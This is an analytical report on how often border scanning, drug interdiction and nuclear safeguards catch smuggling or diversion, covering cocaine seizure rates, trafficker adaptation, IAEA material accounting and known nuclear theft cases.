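Getting foreign consent may be the hardest part. More than 100 countries and hundreds of port operators would have to agree, and the World Customs Organization, which represents national customs agencies, unanimously opposed the mandate. European and Asian officials warned that other countries might demand the same of American exports. CBO estimated that meeting such demands could roughly double the cost.

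Delay is partly a staffing problem. In 2016, Todd Owen, a senior CBP official, said that every X-ray system he had seen still needed a person to find anything suspicious in the image. FreightWaves reported that the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach then had ten imaging machines between them, and that Owen said they could not inspect thousands of containers a day. Software may eventually change this, but CBP had not started using its own image-checking software by September 2025 and was still asking companies for information about such systems in April 2026.

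False alarms would add to the delay. If officers imaged all 12 million containers and wrongly flagged 1% of them, they would have 120,000 harmless containers to search each year, or about 330 a day.

Jayson Ahern, acting head of U.S. Customs and Border Protection in 2009, told Congress that "100 percent scanning is not 100 percent security." One reason is that smugglers could switch to trucks, trains, tunnels, private yachts or aircraft. The Congressional Budget Office noted this risk and said more container scanning would make those routes more attractive. It could not say how much any of its options would reduce nuclear smuggling.

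### Scanning vehicles at the land border

In January 2021, Congress told CBP to plan for scanning, by 2027, every car, truck and freight train that enters the country by land. The main targets are drugs and other contraband. Previously, CBP mostly scanned vehicles that an officer had sent aside for a closer look. It now puts many scanners before the inspection booth, so every vehicle in the lane is scanned unless the driver chooses an opt-out lane.

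*Border Security* (Benedict, 2026), a GAO testimony, reports that CBP's scanning program received more than $2.1 billion from fiscal years 2019 to 2024. Coverage rose, but most vehicles still crossed without a scan. The Congressional Research Service gives lower shares of cars and trucks scanned in the same year, which suggests that CBP's coverage figures, including the one for sea containers, are approximate.

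| Entering the United States | Imaged in 2020, GAO | Imaged in 2024, GAO | Imaged in 2024, Congressional Research Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 2% | 8% | 1% |
| Trucks | 16% | 27% | 15% |
| Rail cars | – | – | 98% |
| Sea containers | – | – | 2% |

Rail is probably easier to cover because trains cross at few places. CBP thought it needed 434 more scanners to scan everything at the land borders, and only 32 of those were for trains.

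CBP had ordered 153 of those 434 scanners, and 52 were fully working in February 2025. It did not expect to finish installing the rest of that order until December 2029. Many crossings needed new power lines or buildings, and the estimated cost of installing each truck scanner rose from $1.3 million to $4.1 million in three years. Breakdowns and staff shortages kept some crossings from fully using their finished scanners.

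Sabatino (2026), speaking for CBP at the same hearing as Benedict, was more optimistic in *Smarter Borders, Safer Nation*. Sabatino said the agency aimed to scan 40% of cars and 70% of trucks at the southwest border by the end of September 2026. Officers had made over 17 million scans of vehicles, rail cars and sea containers in fiscal year 2025, which led to the seizure of 110,000 pounds of drugs. These figures show that scanners find a lot, but the miss rate also depends on the amount of drugs that got through, which is unknown.

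Smugglers can also choose where to cross. Benedict found that CBP's plan included no car scanners for nine southwest crossings, which handled 38% of the cars entering across that border. The nine included the two busiest, San Ysidro and Otay Mesa in California. The three biggest lacked space for scanners, and the X-ray machines can interfere with nearby radiation detectors. In June 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan (2026) wrote to CBP that cartels were known to use the two California crossings, and repeated her request from months earlier for scanning rates and plans.

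Drivers at crossings without the new scanners still face officers, dogs and possible searches. But if smugglers moved there to avoid the scanners, scanning more cars elsewhere would barely raise the share of smuggling attempts that CBP stops.

A scanner that missed every hidden package could still meet CBP's three main performance targets, which measure only coverage or working hours. Since 2015, the agency has aimed for its scanners to be available 95% of the time, to inspect all high-risk trucks and containers, and to inspect all cargo and mail that officers have singled out. In 2024, average availability was 90%. CBP has not reported results for the other two targets because, officials told GAO, they are unclear how the agency meant to define or measure them.

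## What share of smuggled drugs is seized

Governments seize roughly 40% to 45% of the cocaine produced worldwide, though the true share could be anywhere from about 30% to 60%. Analysts have to estimate total production from the size of the coca crop, because nobody weighs the cocaine that gets through. Seizures on this scale have not made cocaine scarce. Production roughly quadrupled between 2014 and 2024, and wholesale prices in Europe have fallen since late 2023.

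### From coca fields to a seizure rate

Nearly all cocaine comes from Colombia, Peru and Bolivia, so analysts know where to look for coca plants. To estimate production, they measure the planted area and multiply it by the average leaf yield and by the amount of cocaine a laboratory can extract from a tonne of leaves. They then subtract seizures to estimate the amount available to users, which they can check against separate estimates of consumption.

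The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) put cocaine production in 2023 at 3,708 tonnes and seizures at 2,275 tonnes, according to ReliefWeb. Dividing seizures by production gives a rate of 61%. That is too high, mainly because production is measured in pure cocaine, while seizures are not adjusted for purity. A tonne of powder that is 70% cocaine counts as a full tonne seized but contains only 700 kilograms of cocaine. UNODC's *Drug Trafficking and Cultivation* notes that countries often report the weight of a load with its cutting agents included. Correcting for this accurately would require data on the purity of individual loads, which UNODC generally lacks.

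Seizure totals also count some cocaine twice. Large seizures at sea often involve several agencies or countries, and more than one may report the same load, as UNODC warned in a 2012 passage reproduced in Drug Policy Facts' *Misleading Official Statistics on Interdiction and Seizures*. The uncorrected figures for 2010 would have given a seizure rate of 65% to 88%.

Seizure figures can be roughly corrected for purity using UNODC's *Cocaine purities*, which gives average wholesale purities in 2024 of 67% in Europe, 72% in North America and 76% in the rest of the Americas. Cyprus Mail's *Global trade in cocaine methamphetamine is booming* (2026) puts production that year at about 4,100 tonnes, and *Ecuador ports and bananas fuel record global cocaine trade, UN finds* (Palacios, 2026) gives a plausible range of 3,800 to 4,700 tonnes. Palacios also reports that Colombia seized about 966 tonnes,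 roughly 40% of the world total, which implies worldwide seizures of about 2,400 tonnes.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Production, pure | 3,708 tonnes | 4,100 tonnes |
| Seizures, as reported | 2,275 tonnes | about 2,400 tonnes |
| Seizure rate with no correction | 61% | 59% |
| Seizure rate if seized cocaine was 76% pure | 47% | 44% |
| Seizure rate if seized cocaine was 67% pure | 41% | 39% |

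Weighting the purities by where governments made their seizures gives a seizure rate of about 43% for 2024. Large loads may be purer than this weighted average. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *European Drug Trends Monitor* (2026) reports that Belgian forensic scientists analyzed 53 cocaine blocks in 2024 and found a median purity of 93% among those that contained any cocaine. If all seized cocaine were that pure and production were at the bottom of UNODC's range, the seizure rate would be 59%. If seized cocaine were 67% pure, a tenth of the reported weight came from double counting and production were at the top of the range, the rate would be 31%.

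The production estimate can also change when nothing in the fields has. NDTV reported that the 34% jump in estimated production in 2023 came partly from updated yield data. If the older yield figures were too low, earlier production estimates were also too low, and earlier seizure rates were too high.

Consumption provides only a weak check on the seized share. Subtracting the purity-corrected seizures from 2024 production leaves about 2,300 to 2,500 tonnes. UNRIC's *Europe, the world's second-largest market for cocaine* (2026) reports that Europe's 5.5 million users are 22% of the world's, which implies 25 million users worldwide and 90 to 100 grams of pure cocaine for each that year. According to UNODC's *Global cocaine market*, the amount available could have quadrupled between 2015 and 2024, but the number of users grew much more slowly. Each user may be taking more cocaine, surveys may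 be missing users, or traffickers may be holding stocks. UNODC may also be overestimating production, in which case governments seize a larger share than the table suggests.

### Counting known shipments

The United States also estimates how much cocaine moves through the "transit zone", an area of more than seven million square miles that includes Central America, Mexico, the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. In 1989, American agencies set a goal of intercepting half of incoming cocaine within ten years, and a year later they raised it to 65%. They could not reliably calculate the rate because they did not know how much cocaine traffickers had sent.

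Officials eventually decided to count shipments. *Reliable drug war data*, a 2020 paper by McSweeney, describes how this works. Agencies log suspected shipments using wiretaps, radar, satellite images and informants. Officials meet every three months to review the evidence, and between 2013 and 2018 they rejected 46% of the suspected shipments. For each remaining shipment, they record whether traffickers delivered the cocaine, lost it or had it seized. Lost cocaine includes loads that crews threw overboard and loads on boats that turned back.

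| Fiscal year | Known shipments | Stopped | Stop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1,482 | 93 | 6.3% |
| 2014 | 1,397 | 135 | 9.7% |
| 2015 | 2,218 | 192 | 8.7% |
| 2016 | 4,575 | 322 | 7.0% |
| 2017 | 4,251 | 309 | 7.3% |
| 2018 | 3,854 | 245 | 6.4% |

The average over the six years is 7.5%. American and allied forces stopped more than three times as many shipments in 2016 as in 2013, but the stop rate hardly changed because the number of known shipments also tripled.

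The rate may be higher by weight than by number of shipments. Authorities removed 335 tonnes in the transit zone in 2015, or 27% of the estimated flow of 1,254 tonnes. This figure and the 9% of shipments don't cover exactly the same routes, but one would expect such a gap if forces concentrated on the biggest loads.

The database has errors that push the stop rate in opposite directions. It leaves out an unknown amount of cocaine in container ships and misses shipments in places nobody watches, so the true rate could be lower. But when a load gets through, analysts estimate its weight from the capacity of the boat or plane, which may exaggerate the flow and make the stop rate look too low. In 2017 the Coast Guard seized 224 tonnes, or 8.2% of the cocaine moving by sea in non-commercial vessels. That implies a flow of about 2,700 tonnes, although UNODC estimated world production that year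 at 1,976 tonnes of pure cocaine. Impurities in the smuggled cocaine could explain the difference only if nearly all the world's cocaine had traveled by those routes. Either the American analysts overestimated the flow or UNODC underestimated production.

The low American rates and UNODC's high ones measure different things, though McSweeney treats the former as evidence against the latter. The American rates cover one part of the journey, while the world total includes every seizure from South American laboratories to European streets. If four successive stages each stopped 12% of the cocaine reaching them, together they would stop 40%. Governments make most of their seizures early in the journey, and South America accounted for 64% of the weight seized in 2024, according to UNODC's *Cocaine manufacture and seizures*.

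American reports also give much higher success rates. One study credited the military task force that coordinates interdiction with disrupting 87% of the shipments it monitored. Its ships and planes were already tracking these few shipments, so the figure measures how often crews complete an interception once they have begun one. The main difficulty is having a ship close enough to stop the traffickers, rather than finding them. The task force logged 8,172 alerts in 2018, and Latin American newspapers regularly print maps of the routes it has tracked.

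### Heroin, fentanyl and the American border

A UN report quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Interdiction Estimate Accuracy* put the 1998 interception rate for opiates, the group of drugs that includes heroin, at 17%. The cocaine rate that year was 46%, so high by comparison that the UN analysts doubted their own estimate of cocaine production. The opiate figure is far too old to describe the trade today.

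Chemists make fentanyl and methamphetamine from other chemicals, so neither drug has a crop to measure. UNODC instead uses the trend in seizures to infer that methamphetamine production is growing by 13% a year. Analysts can't use that estimate to work out what share of methamphetamine police seize, because better policing would increase both the seizures and the apparent production.

Consumption estimates offer another way to calculate the share seized at the southwest border of the United States. Officers seized about 9 tonnes of cocaine there in 2015, seizures nationwide came to about 28 tonnes, and Americans used an estimated 108 tonnes. If all the cocaine used or seized had crossed that border, officers there would have caught 6% or 7% of it. Some cocaine arrives by other routes, so the true rate could be higher, but McSweeney suspects that the consumption estimate is too low, which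 would make the rate lower. A similar calculation for fentanyl would be harder, since dealers mix it into other drugs and many users don't know they have taken it.

### How smugglers absorb losses

Smugglers can make up for seizures by sending more. If officers seize 40% of the drugs, smugglers must send 167 tonnes to deliver 100. If officers improve and seize 50%, smugglers must send 200 tonnes. Seizures rise from 67 tonnes to 100, but users still get the same amount.

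Whether this pays depends on the cost of a lost load. Suppose it costs €5,000 (an invented figure) to buy a kilogram of cocaine in South America and ship it to Belgium. If officers seize a share s of the loads, each delivered kilogram costs €5,000 / (1 − s), which is about €8,300 at a 40% seizure rate and €10,000 at 50%. Belgian and Dutch wholesale prices were about €15,000 to €16,000 in 2025, so the smuggler would make money until officers seized about two thirds of the loads.

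Dividing a shipment makes losses more predictable. A trafficker who sends a tonne in one load has a 40% chance of losing everything. Sending ten separate loads of 100 kilograms leaves the average loss at 400 kilograms but cuts the chance of losing everything to about 1 in 10,000, if the outcomes are independent. GI-TOC's sources in Antwerp and Rotterdam describe this approach as accepting "calculated losses".

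Global figures fit this account. UNODC found a correlation of 0.95 between yearly cocaine production and seizures from 2005 to 2024. If officers catch a fairly steady share of what traffickers send, record seizures mostly reflect how much cocaine was produced.

### The shift away from Europe's biggest ports

Traffickers used to send much of Europe's cocaine in large shipments through Antwerp and Rotterdam, often hidden among fruit. After the ports tightened their controls, the quantity seized there fell sharply. The total seized in the European Union fell from 419 tonnes in 2023 to 330 tonnes in 2024, according to *Cocaine* (2026), from the EU's drugs agency (EUDA). The quantity fell by 64% in Belgium, 45% in Germany and 36% in the Netherlands. But France seized a record 53.5 tonnes, and the number of seizures across the EU rose.

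Cocaine loads became smaller. GI-TOC reports that Dutch authorities seized 22 shipments of more than a tonne in 2021 and 8 in 2024. Seizures of shipments under 100 kilograms rose from 89 in 2022 to 115 in 2024. UNODC's *Cocaine seizures in focus* found that seizures rose at many smaller European ports. It also found that South American authorities had seized more containers bound for major European destinations, so seizures at Antwerp and Rotterdam may have fallen partly because some cocaine never left South America.

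Traffickers also changed how they hide the drug. Some dissolve it in liquids or bind it chemically into plastics, which makes it hard for scanners and dogs to detect, and then extract it in European laboratories. EU countries dismantled at least 42 cocaine production sites in 2024, up from 34 the year before. In Ecuador, gangs replace part of a banana shipment with cocaine on the road to the port. The shipping documents still describe a genuine exporter's bananas, so customs officers who use them to choose containers have little reason to inspect that one.

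Traffickers have made similar changes in the transit zone for decades. In 1998 alone, they switched their main routes and types of boats and planes, and spread over an area larger than the contiguous United States. McSweeney cites a later computer model of traffickers' choices, which predicted that more interdiction would keep spreading them into new areas.

American forces began attacking suspected drug boats in September 2025. The latest worldwide production and seizure figures are for 2024, too early to show whether the strikes reduced the flow. GI-TOC's researchers still found cocaine plentiful in Europe up to February 2026, but most of Europe's supply comes in commercial ships, which the strikes do not target. At the 2018 level of 3,854 known shipments a year, forces would have to stop about 385 more each year to raise the share stopped by ten percentage points.

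### Prices and purity

Seizures do not appear to be making cocaine scarce, since scarcity would be expected to make dealers charge more or dilute it more. Wholesale prices in Belgium and the Netherlands fell from around €25,000 a kilogram or more to €15,000–16,000 in 2025. In Barcelona they were €12,000–14,000. One source told GI-TOC that "cocaine arrives so fast we don't have time to cut it anymore."

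Street prices for cocaine have stayed at about €45 to €65 a gram, but buyers get more of the drug for their money. GI-TOC estimates that €50 bought about a gram at 30% to 40% purity between 2021 and 2024, and 0.6 to 0.7 grams at 70% to 80% purity in 2025 and 2026. By those figures, the amount of pure cocaine €50 buys rose by almost half. This probably overstates the increase, because official data show that average street purity was already between 64% and 75% in half of European countries in 2024. EUDA still reports a long-term improvement for buyers, with purity 44% higher in 2024 than in 2014 and a lower retail price.

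Prices also fell in the United States while interdiction grew. A 2001 government study found that wholesale prices dropped from about $46 a gram in 1991 to under $30 in 2000, and that military operations in the transit zone had, at best, brief and local effects on them.

### Whether interdiction works by raising costs

Supporters of interdiction can fairly reply that it doesn't need to stop every load. Seizures raise smugglers' costs and therefore the price of the drug, which discourages some people from using it. Falling prices don't refute this, because prices might have fallen further without seizures. Without any interdiction, traffickers could ship cocaine as openly and cheaply as coffee, and it would surely cost much less than €50 a gram.

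It is much less clear that additional interdiction raises the price substantially. In the invented example, increasing the seizure rate from 40% to 50% adds about €1,700 to the cost of a delivered kilogram, or €1.70 a gram. That is about 3% of the street price, and officers would have to seize 50% more cocaine to achieve it. Most of the street price comes from what dealers add after the cocaine reaches Europe.

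In its report on 2021, UNODC said that seizures had grown faster than production and had contained the supply to some extent, according to ThePrint. UNODC later estimated that the available supply could have quadrupled by 2024, which suggests that the containment did not last.

Stopping production has had a larger effect, at least for heroin. Afghan opium production collapsed in 2023 after the Taliban banned it, and heroin supply and use declined. The Taliban controlled the land where the poppies grew, whereas border officers have to find drugs that smugglers have hidden. But other drugs may be replacing heroin. Reports of new synthetic opioids, which laboratories can make without poppies, rose by more than 80% in Europe in 2024.

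### When one delivery is enough

The cocaine trade shows that adversaries can succeed against a defense that stops a large share of their attempts. A trafficker who loses four of every ten loads still has a good business, and splitting a shipment into several loads only makes the income steadier. Splitting is much more useful to an attacker who needs just one load to arrive. If each load had a 40% chance of being seized, independently of the others, at least one of ten would arrive 99.99% of the time.

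That applies only to weapons an attacker can divide or copy, such as a germ, and not to a single stolen nuclear device. Raising costs may also work better against terrorists than against traffickers. A cartel can use money from sales to replace what it loses and hire another crew, but terrorists have no sales, so any arrest could end their plot.

The seizure rate for cocaine is a poor estimate of the chance of catching a smuggled weapon. Police learn about cocaine shipments from informants in a trade with thousands of participants, and they would have far fewer chances to learn about a single attack planned by a small group. But traffickers can afford bribes, submarines and chemists that few terrorists could.

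## How well nuclear material is accounted for and guarded

Nuclear plants measure their plutonium and enriched uranium, whereas nobody measures the cocaine that gets past customs. But at a large plant, ordinary measurement error can amount to about ten bombs' worth of plutonium a year. Seals, cameras and more frequent accounting help, but only while a government lets inspectors in. Known thefts have involved much smaller amounts, and police usually found the material before anyone reported it missing.

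Two separate systems protect nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, runs international safeguards, which aim to detect whether a government is secretly moving material from peaceful uses into weapons (diversion). Each country is responsible for its own physical security (guards, fences, alarms and background checks), which aims to stop thieves and saboteurs. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, points out that the IAEA has no formal authority over threats from groups inside a country. But accounts accurate enough to reveal a diversion would also help a plant notice theft by its own staff.

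Safeguards inspectors can only raise an alarm. Catching a diversion stops it only if other governments act in time.

### How the accounts work

Inspectors check nuclear material much as auditors check a warehouse. The operator adds what came in (X) to the opening stock (PB), subtracts what went out (Y), and compares the result with the measured closing stock (PE). The difference is called material unaccounted for (MUF), which the IAEA writes as MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE. A plant that starts with 100 kg, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg should have 110 kg. If it finds 108 kg, its MUF is 2 kg.

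At most reactors and storage sites, nuclear material comes in fuel assemblies or containers that inspectors can count, so the amount of material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. Plants that process powders, liquids or gases nearly always have some MUF, because measurements are imperfect and material sticks to pipes and filters.

The IAEA judges a gap against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed to make a first bomb. It also has a target time for detecting a diversion of that size. The table combines the IAEA's quantities and conversion times with the targets Lyman reports.

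| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb components | Target time for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

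The conversion times assume that the government has already built the necessary workshops and made the other parts of the bomb. Such a government could turn plutonium metal into bomb components weeks before inspectors were due to notice the loss. The IAEA may also allow itself more time to detect a loss in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear work.

When inspectors check a random sample of items, they commonly plan for a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of catching a diversion, and they usually set the false-alarm rate at about 1%. The IAEA notes that the actual chance of catching a diversion can be lower because instruments may not detect tampering. Even a 90% chance leaves a 10% miss rate, which is ten times too high to meet the 1% target against one attempt a year. A 50% chance of exposure may still deter a government that fears sanctions or an attack.

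### Measurement error at a large plant

Reprocessing plants dissolve spent reactor fuel in acid and separate out the plutonium. The Rokkasho plant in northern Japan is designed to process 800 tonnes of fuel a year, which could yield about 8,000 kg of plutonium. The IAEA expects a reprocessing plant's plutonium accounts to have a standard error of 1%. For Rokkasho, that is about 80 kg a year, or ten significant quantities.

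In a 1990 paper that Lyman revisits, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated how large a loss must be for inspectors to detect it reliably. To keep false alarms to 5%, inspectors can treat a gap as suspicious only when it exceeds 1.645 standard errors, or 132 kg. To have a 95% chance of crossing that threshold, a loss must be 1.645 standard errors above it, or 263 kg. Miller used a slightly lower throughput and got 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities.

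The table gives the chance that a loss would set off an alarm if the plant closed its accounts once a year and the errors followed a normal distribution.

| Plutonium missing | Chance of an alarm, 5% false-alarm rate | Chance of an alarm, 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1% |
| 8 kg | 6% | 1.3% |
| 80 kg | 26% | 9% |
| 160 kg | 64% | 37% |
| 263 kg | 95% | 83% |

Yearly accounts alone are therefore almost useless for detecting the loss of enough material for one bomb. Lyman argues that inspectors should tolerate more false alarms, as airports have since 2001, but this would help little here. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the loss of 8 kg would set off an alarm only 23% of the time. To detect that loss 95% of the time with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the plant would have to cut its measurement error from 1% to about 0.03%.

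Lyman takes the IAEA's unchanged 1% figure as a sign that measurements had barely improved between 1990 and 2001. It was still 1% in the agency's 2022 glossary. But the IAEA set the figure in the 1970s as a level that plants should be able to achieve, so it doesn't show how well the best plants measure today.

### Frequent accounts, seals and cameras

Closing the accounts more often makes a sudden loss easier to see. The plant would handle about 154 kg of plutonium in an average week, so a 1% error would be only 1.5 kg. A loss of 8 kg in one week would stand out, as Miller also found. Even with a threshold high enough to limit false alarms to about one every 20 years, weekly accounting would detect it about 98% of the time.

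A patient thief could take 8 kg over a year, or about 150 grams a week. If each week's error were independent, the errors would partly cancel out, and the year's total would have a standard error of about 11 kg. At a 5% yearly false-alarm rate, the chance of detecting the loss would be 18%. If the errors came from an instrument that always read slightly high, they would not cancel out, and the chance would fall back toward 6%.

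These weekly figures are also optimistic, because they leave out the plutonium inside the equipment. Emptying and measuring a large plant takes about a week, so operators can't do it every week. Instead, they estimate the contents of the tanks and pipes while the plant runs, a method called near-real-time accountancy. Those estimates add more error.

Inspectors therefore also watch the places where plutonium could leave. Seals show whether somebody has opened a container, cameras record movements, and sensors track the level and density of liquid in tanks. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes how the IAEA built such measures into Rokkasho. The agency judged that just under 100 of the hundreds of tanks there were relevant to safeguards. Inspectors helped calibrate these tanks and used a laser scanner to record the layout of pipes and equipment,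 so that they could later check for changes.

Combining these measures makes cheating harder because the records have to agree. At an older German plant, inspectors copied readings from recorders on 25 tanks. The operator owned the recorders, but Ehinger and Johnson judged that falsifying readings consistently across several of them would have taken great effort.

Safeguards at Rokkasho also had gaps. Inspectors could not check every relevant feature of the design, and they sometimes lost track of the parts they had checked. Workers had to cut away part of the main measuring tank after air trapped inside it caused false pressure readings. To save money, the IAEA agreed to share a laboratory with the operator, which Lyman considers an opportunity for tampering.

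No published figure shows what share of attempts the whole system would stop. Lyman had seen no report claiming that Rokkasho would meet the IAEA's detection goals and inferred that the agency doubted it would, but the lack of such a report is weak evidence. His better argument is that the developers called "open and full cooperation" among the IAEA, Japan and the operator the most important factor in their success, and a government that is diverting plutonium will not cooperate in this way.

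### Gaps that took years to explain

Working plants have had large discrepancies in their accounts, although none is publicly known to have been caused by theft. Lyman describes a fuel factory at Tokai, in Japan, where plutonium powder stuck to the equipment. By 1994, the material unaccounted for (MUF) had reached about 69 kg. Instruments could measure the stuck powder only to within about 15%, or 10 kg, so inspectors could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. The operator resisted opening the equipment until an advocacy group made the dispute public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and said in November 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kg.

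In 2003, Japan announced that the plutonium measured since 1977 at the reprocessing plant on the same site was 206 kg less than the amount reactors had supposedly sent there. A few months later, it attributed 147 kg to waste and radioactive decay, leaving 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubts anyone could have known the amounts in the waste so precisely.

An accident at the Thorp reprocessing plant in Britain tested the accounts against a loss that nobody was trying to hide. A pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium, or 24 significant quantities, onto the floor of a sealed room. The accounting staff noticed an anomaly in March 2005, eight months after the leak began, and the operator confirmed the leak a month later. The accounts did better than the safety instruments, several of which were broken. But Thorp's near-real-time accountancy was meant to reveal such a loss within weeks,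 and the operator and European inspectors had called it "fully operational" in 2001.

### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material and correctly found none missing, but Iraq was secretly building plants to enrich uranium. Some of the work was done at Tuwaitha, the site the inspectors visited, in buildings they didn't enter. Western intelligence agencies knew that Iraq was buying equipment for centrifuges, but they missed much of the program, including a huge effort to enrich uranium with electromagnets. Inspectors uncovered it after the war, when the UN Security Council had given them much wider powers and governments were supplying satellite images and information from defectors.

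Iraq also planned to divert safeguarded material. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash program to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel and make a bomb before inspectors could respond. The Gulf War interrupted this work, so nobody knows whether inspectors would have detected and reported the diversion in time.

North Korea is the clearest success for technical detection. In 1992, it told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. Plutonium slowly decays into americium, so the agency's chemists could estimate when the plutonium in their samples had been separated. They found that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. American satellite images then pointed to two hidden waste sites. North Korea refused to let inspectors visit them, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under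 which it had promised not to make nuclear weapons.

North Korea built a nuclear weapon even after it was caught lying. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze its plutonium production for eight years, but it expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested a weapon in 2006. Intelligence agencies suspected that North Korea was also enriching uranium, but they had not publicly identified the centrifuge plant at Yongbyon before North Korea showed it to visiting American scientists in 2010.

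An exile group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and American, British and French intelligence exposed a second plant, at Fordow, in 2009. Inspectors had found neither. Once they had access, however, they detected traces of enriched uranium that contradicted Iran's account of its work, and in 2023 they found particles enriched to almost 84% at Fordow, where Iran had declared 60%. Inspectors in Iraq had likewise learned a lot about places they could enter but depended largely on others to find the hidden ones. After Iraq, the IAEA sought wider inspection rights through an agreement called the Additional Protocol, but according to Lyman, the agency's head of safeguards conceded that these would not reveal all undeclared work.

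Just before Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that the country had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. This uranium contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Israeli and American strikes destroyed or badly damaged the known enrichment plants, but they ended the inspections there. In November 2026, inspectors had still not returned to any of the bombed sites, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). By then they had not checked the material for 17 months, although the target is to detect any diversion within one month.

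Iran declared a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, the day before the attack, and has never let inspectors see it. The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant* quotes the IAEA as saying it does not know the plant's exact location or "whether it contains nuclear material". Diplomats told Reuters they believe the plant is in a tunnel network at Isfahan.

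A new war began on February 28, 2026, and more nuclear sites came under attack (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Iran says talks on monitoring cannot proceed while it is under military threat, but promises to resume full safeguards when conditions allow (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026)). The United States, Britain, France and Germany warned in November that Iran's enriched uranium stockpile remained unverified (Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026)). Iran has not necessarily diverted the uranium, which may be buried under rubble, but inspectors cannot confirm that from outside.

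Accounting, seals and cameras fail in different ways at a working plant, so they are useful as separate layers. But all three depend on access, so a government can disable them by shutting inspectors out. Other governments then know that something may be wrong, but not how much material is missing or where it has gone.

### Thefts and smuggling

The IAEA also keeps a database of nuclear and other radioactive material that has left official control. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports 4,626 incidents from 1993 through 2025. Of these, 359 were probably linked to trafficking or malicious use, 1,120 had an unknown motive and 3,147 probably had no such link, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Many in the last group involved lost equipment or contaminated scrap metal.

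Not all of the 359 are attempts to sell dangerous material, because the IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)* defines the group to include scams, such as offers of harmless material that the seller claims is nuclear.

Governments reported 236 incidents to the IAEA in 2025, up from 147 in 2024. The IAEA attributes the rise to late reports of earlier incidents, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Reporting is voluntary, and only 34 of the 145 participating countries did so in 2025. A country that reported nothing may have good security, may have failed to notice a theft, or may have chosen not to disclose one.

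The database includes 730 thefts and attempted thefts, mostly of radioactive sources that hospitals and industry use. About 400 took place during transport. That is 12 a year among some 20 million shipments, or fewer than one reported theft per million. This rate is weak evidence of how well guards stop thieves, because thieves target very few shipments. In 59% of the transport thefts, nobody has recovered the material.

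Very few trafficking cases involve material that could fuel a nuclear explosion. An early IAEA fact sheet lists 18 confirmed trafficking incidents with highly enriched uranium or plutonium from 1993 to 2004. A later one, IAEA (2019), lists 12 with highly enriched uranium and 2 with plutonium up to 2018. The count probably fell because the agency had changed its categories. Most incidents involved grams, and the last seizure of a kilogram or more was in 1994, according to Physics Today.

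The table shows five of the largest known cases, including one from before the database began. All the material is thought to have come from Russia, where security weakened after the Soviet Union collapsed.

| Case | Material | How it came to light | Whether the facility had reported a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luch institute near Moscow, 1992 | 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium | Police arrested the thief over other stolen goods | No |
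| Naval fuel store in Murmansk, 1993 | About 4.5 kg of uranium enriched to about 20% | Guards found signs of a break-in | Yes |
| St Petersburg, 1994 | About 3 kg of highly enriched uranium | Police caught people trying to sell it | No known report |
| Munich airport, 1994 | 363 grams of plutonium | German agents posed as buyers | No known report |
| Prague, 1994 | 2.7 kg of highly enriched uranium | Police seized it from a car | No known report |

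None of these five seizures contained much more than a tenth of a significant quantity. But the owner is known to have noticed the loss before the seizure in only one case.

The Luch case shows how measurement error can hide the theft of nuclear material. Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* describes how a chemical engineer who had worked at Luch for years carried out material over five months, in amounts small enough to pass as ordinary processing losses. The engineer had no buyer and was caught only because police suspected a theft of equipment.

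Many of the other thieves also took the material first and looked for a buyer later, which exposed them to informants and undercover police. A thief who already had a buyer would be harder to catch. The IAEA does not know how many sales have succeeded, so these cases cannot show what share of sales go undetected.

### Tests of physical security

Undercover tests by GAO show how easily a determined buyer can get radioactive material that can't produce a nuclear explosion. In tests reported in 2016, investigators obtained a license and a seller's agreement to supply a dangerous amount in one of three attempts. In tests reported in 2022, they bought such material from two American companies. A buyer could use it in a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. Such a bomb would probably kill far fewer people than a nuclear weapon but could make part of a city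 unusable for years.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tests power plants with mock attacks. In the 1990s, these exposed serious weaknesses at about half of the plants tested. GAO found in 2003 that plants had known the dates in advance and that some had added guards for the tests, so security may have been weaker on an ordinary day. Under a tougher program that began in 2004, the attackers have succeeded in a small minority of exercises, but plants still get advance notice. The exercises measure protection against sabotage, and fuel for American power reactors is not enriched enough for a bomb, so the results are only indirect evidence about the theft of bomb material.

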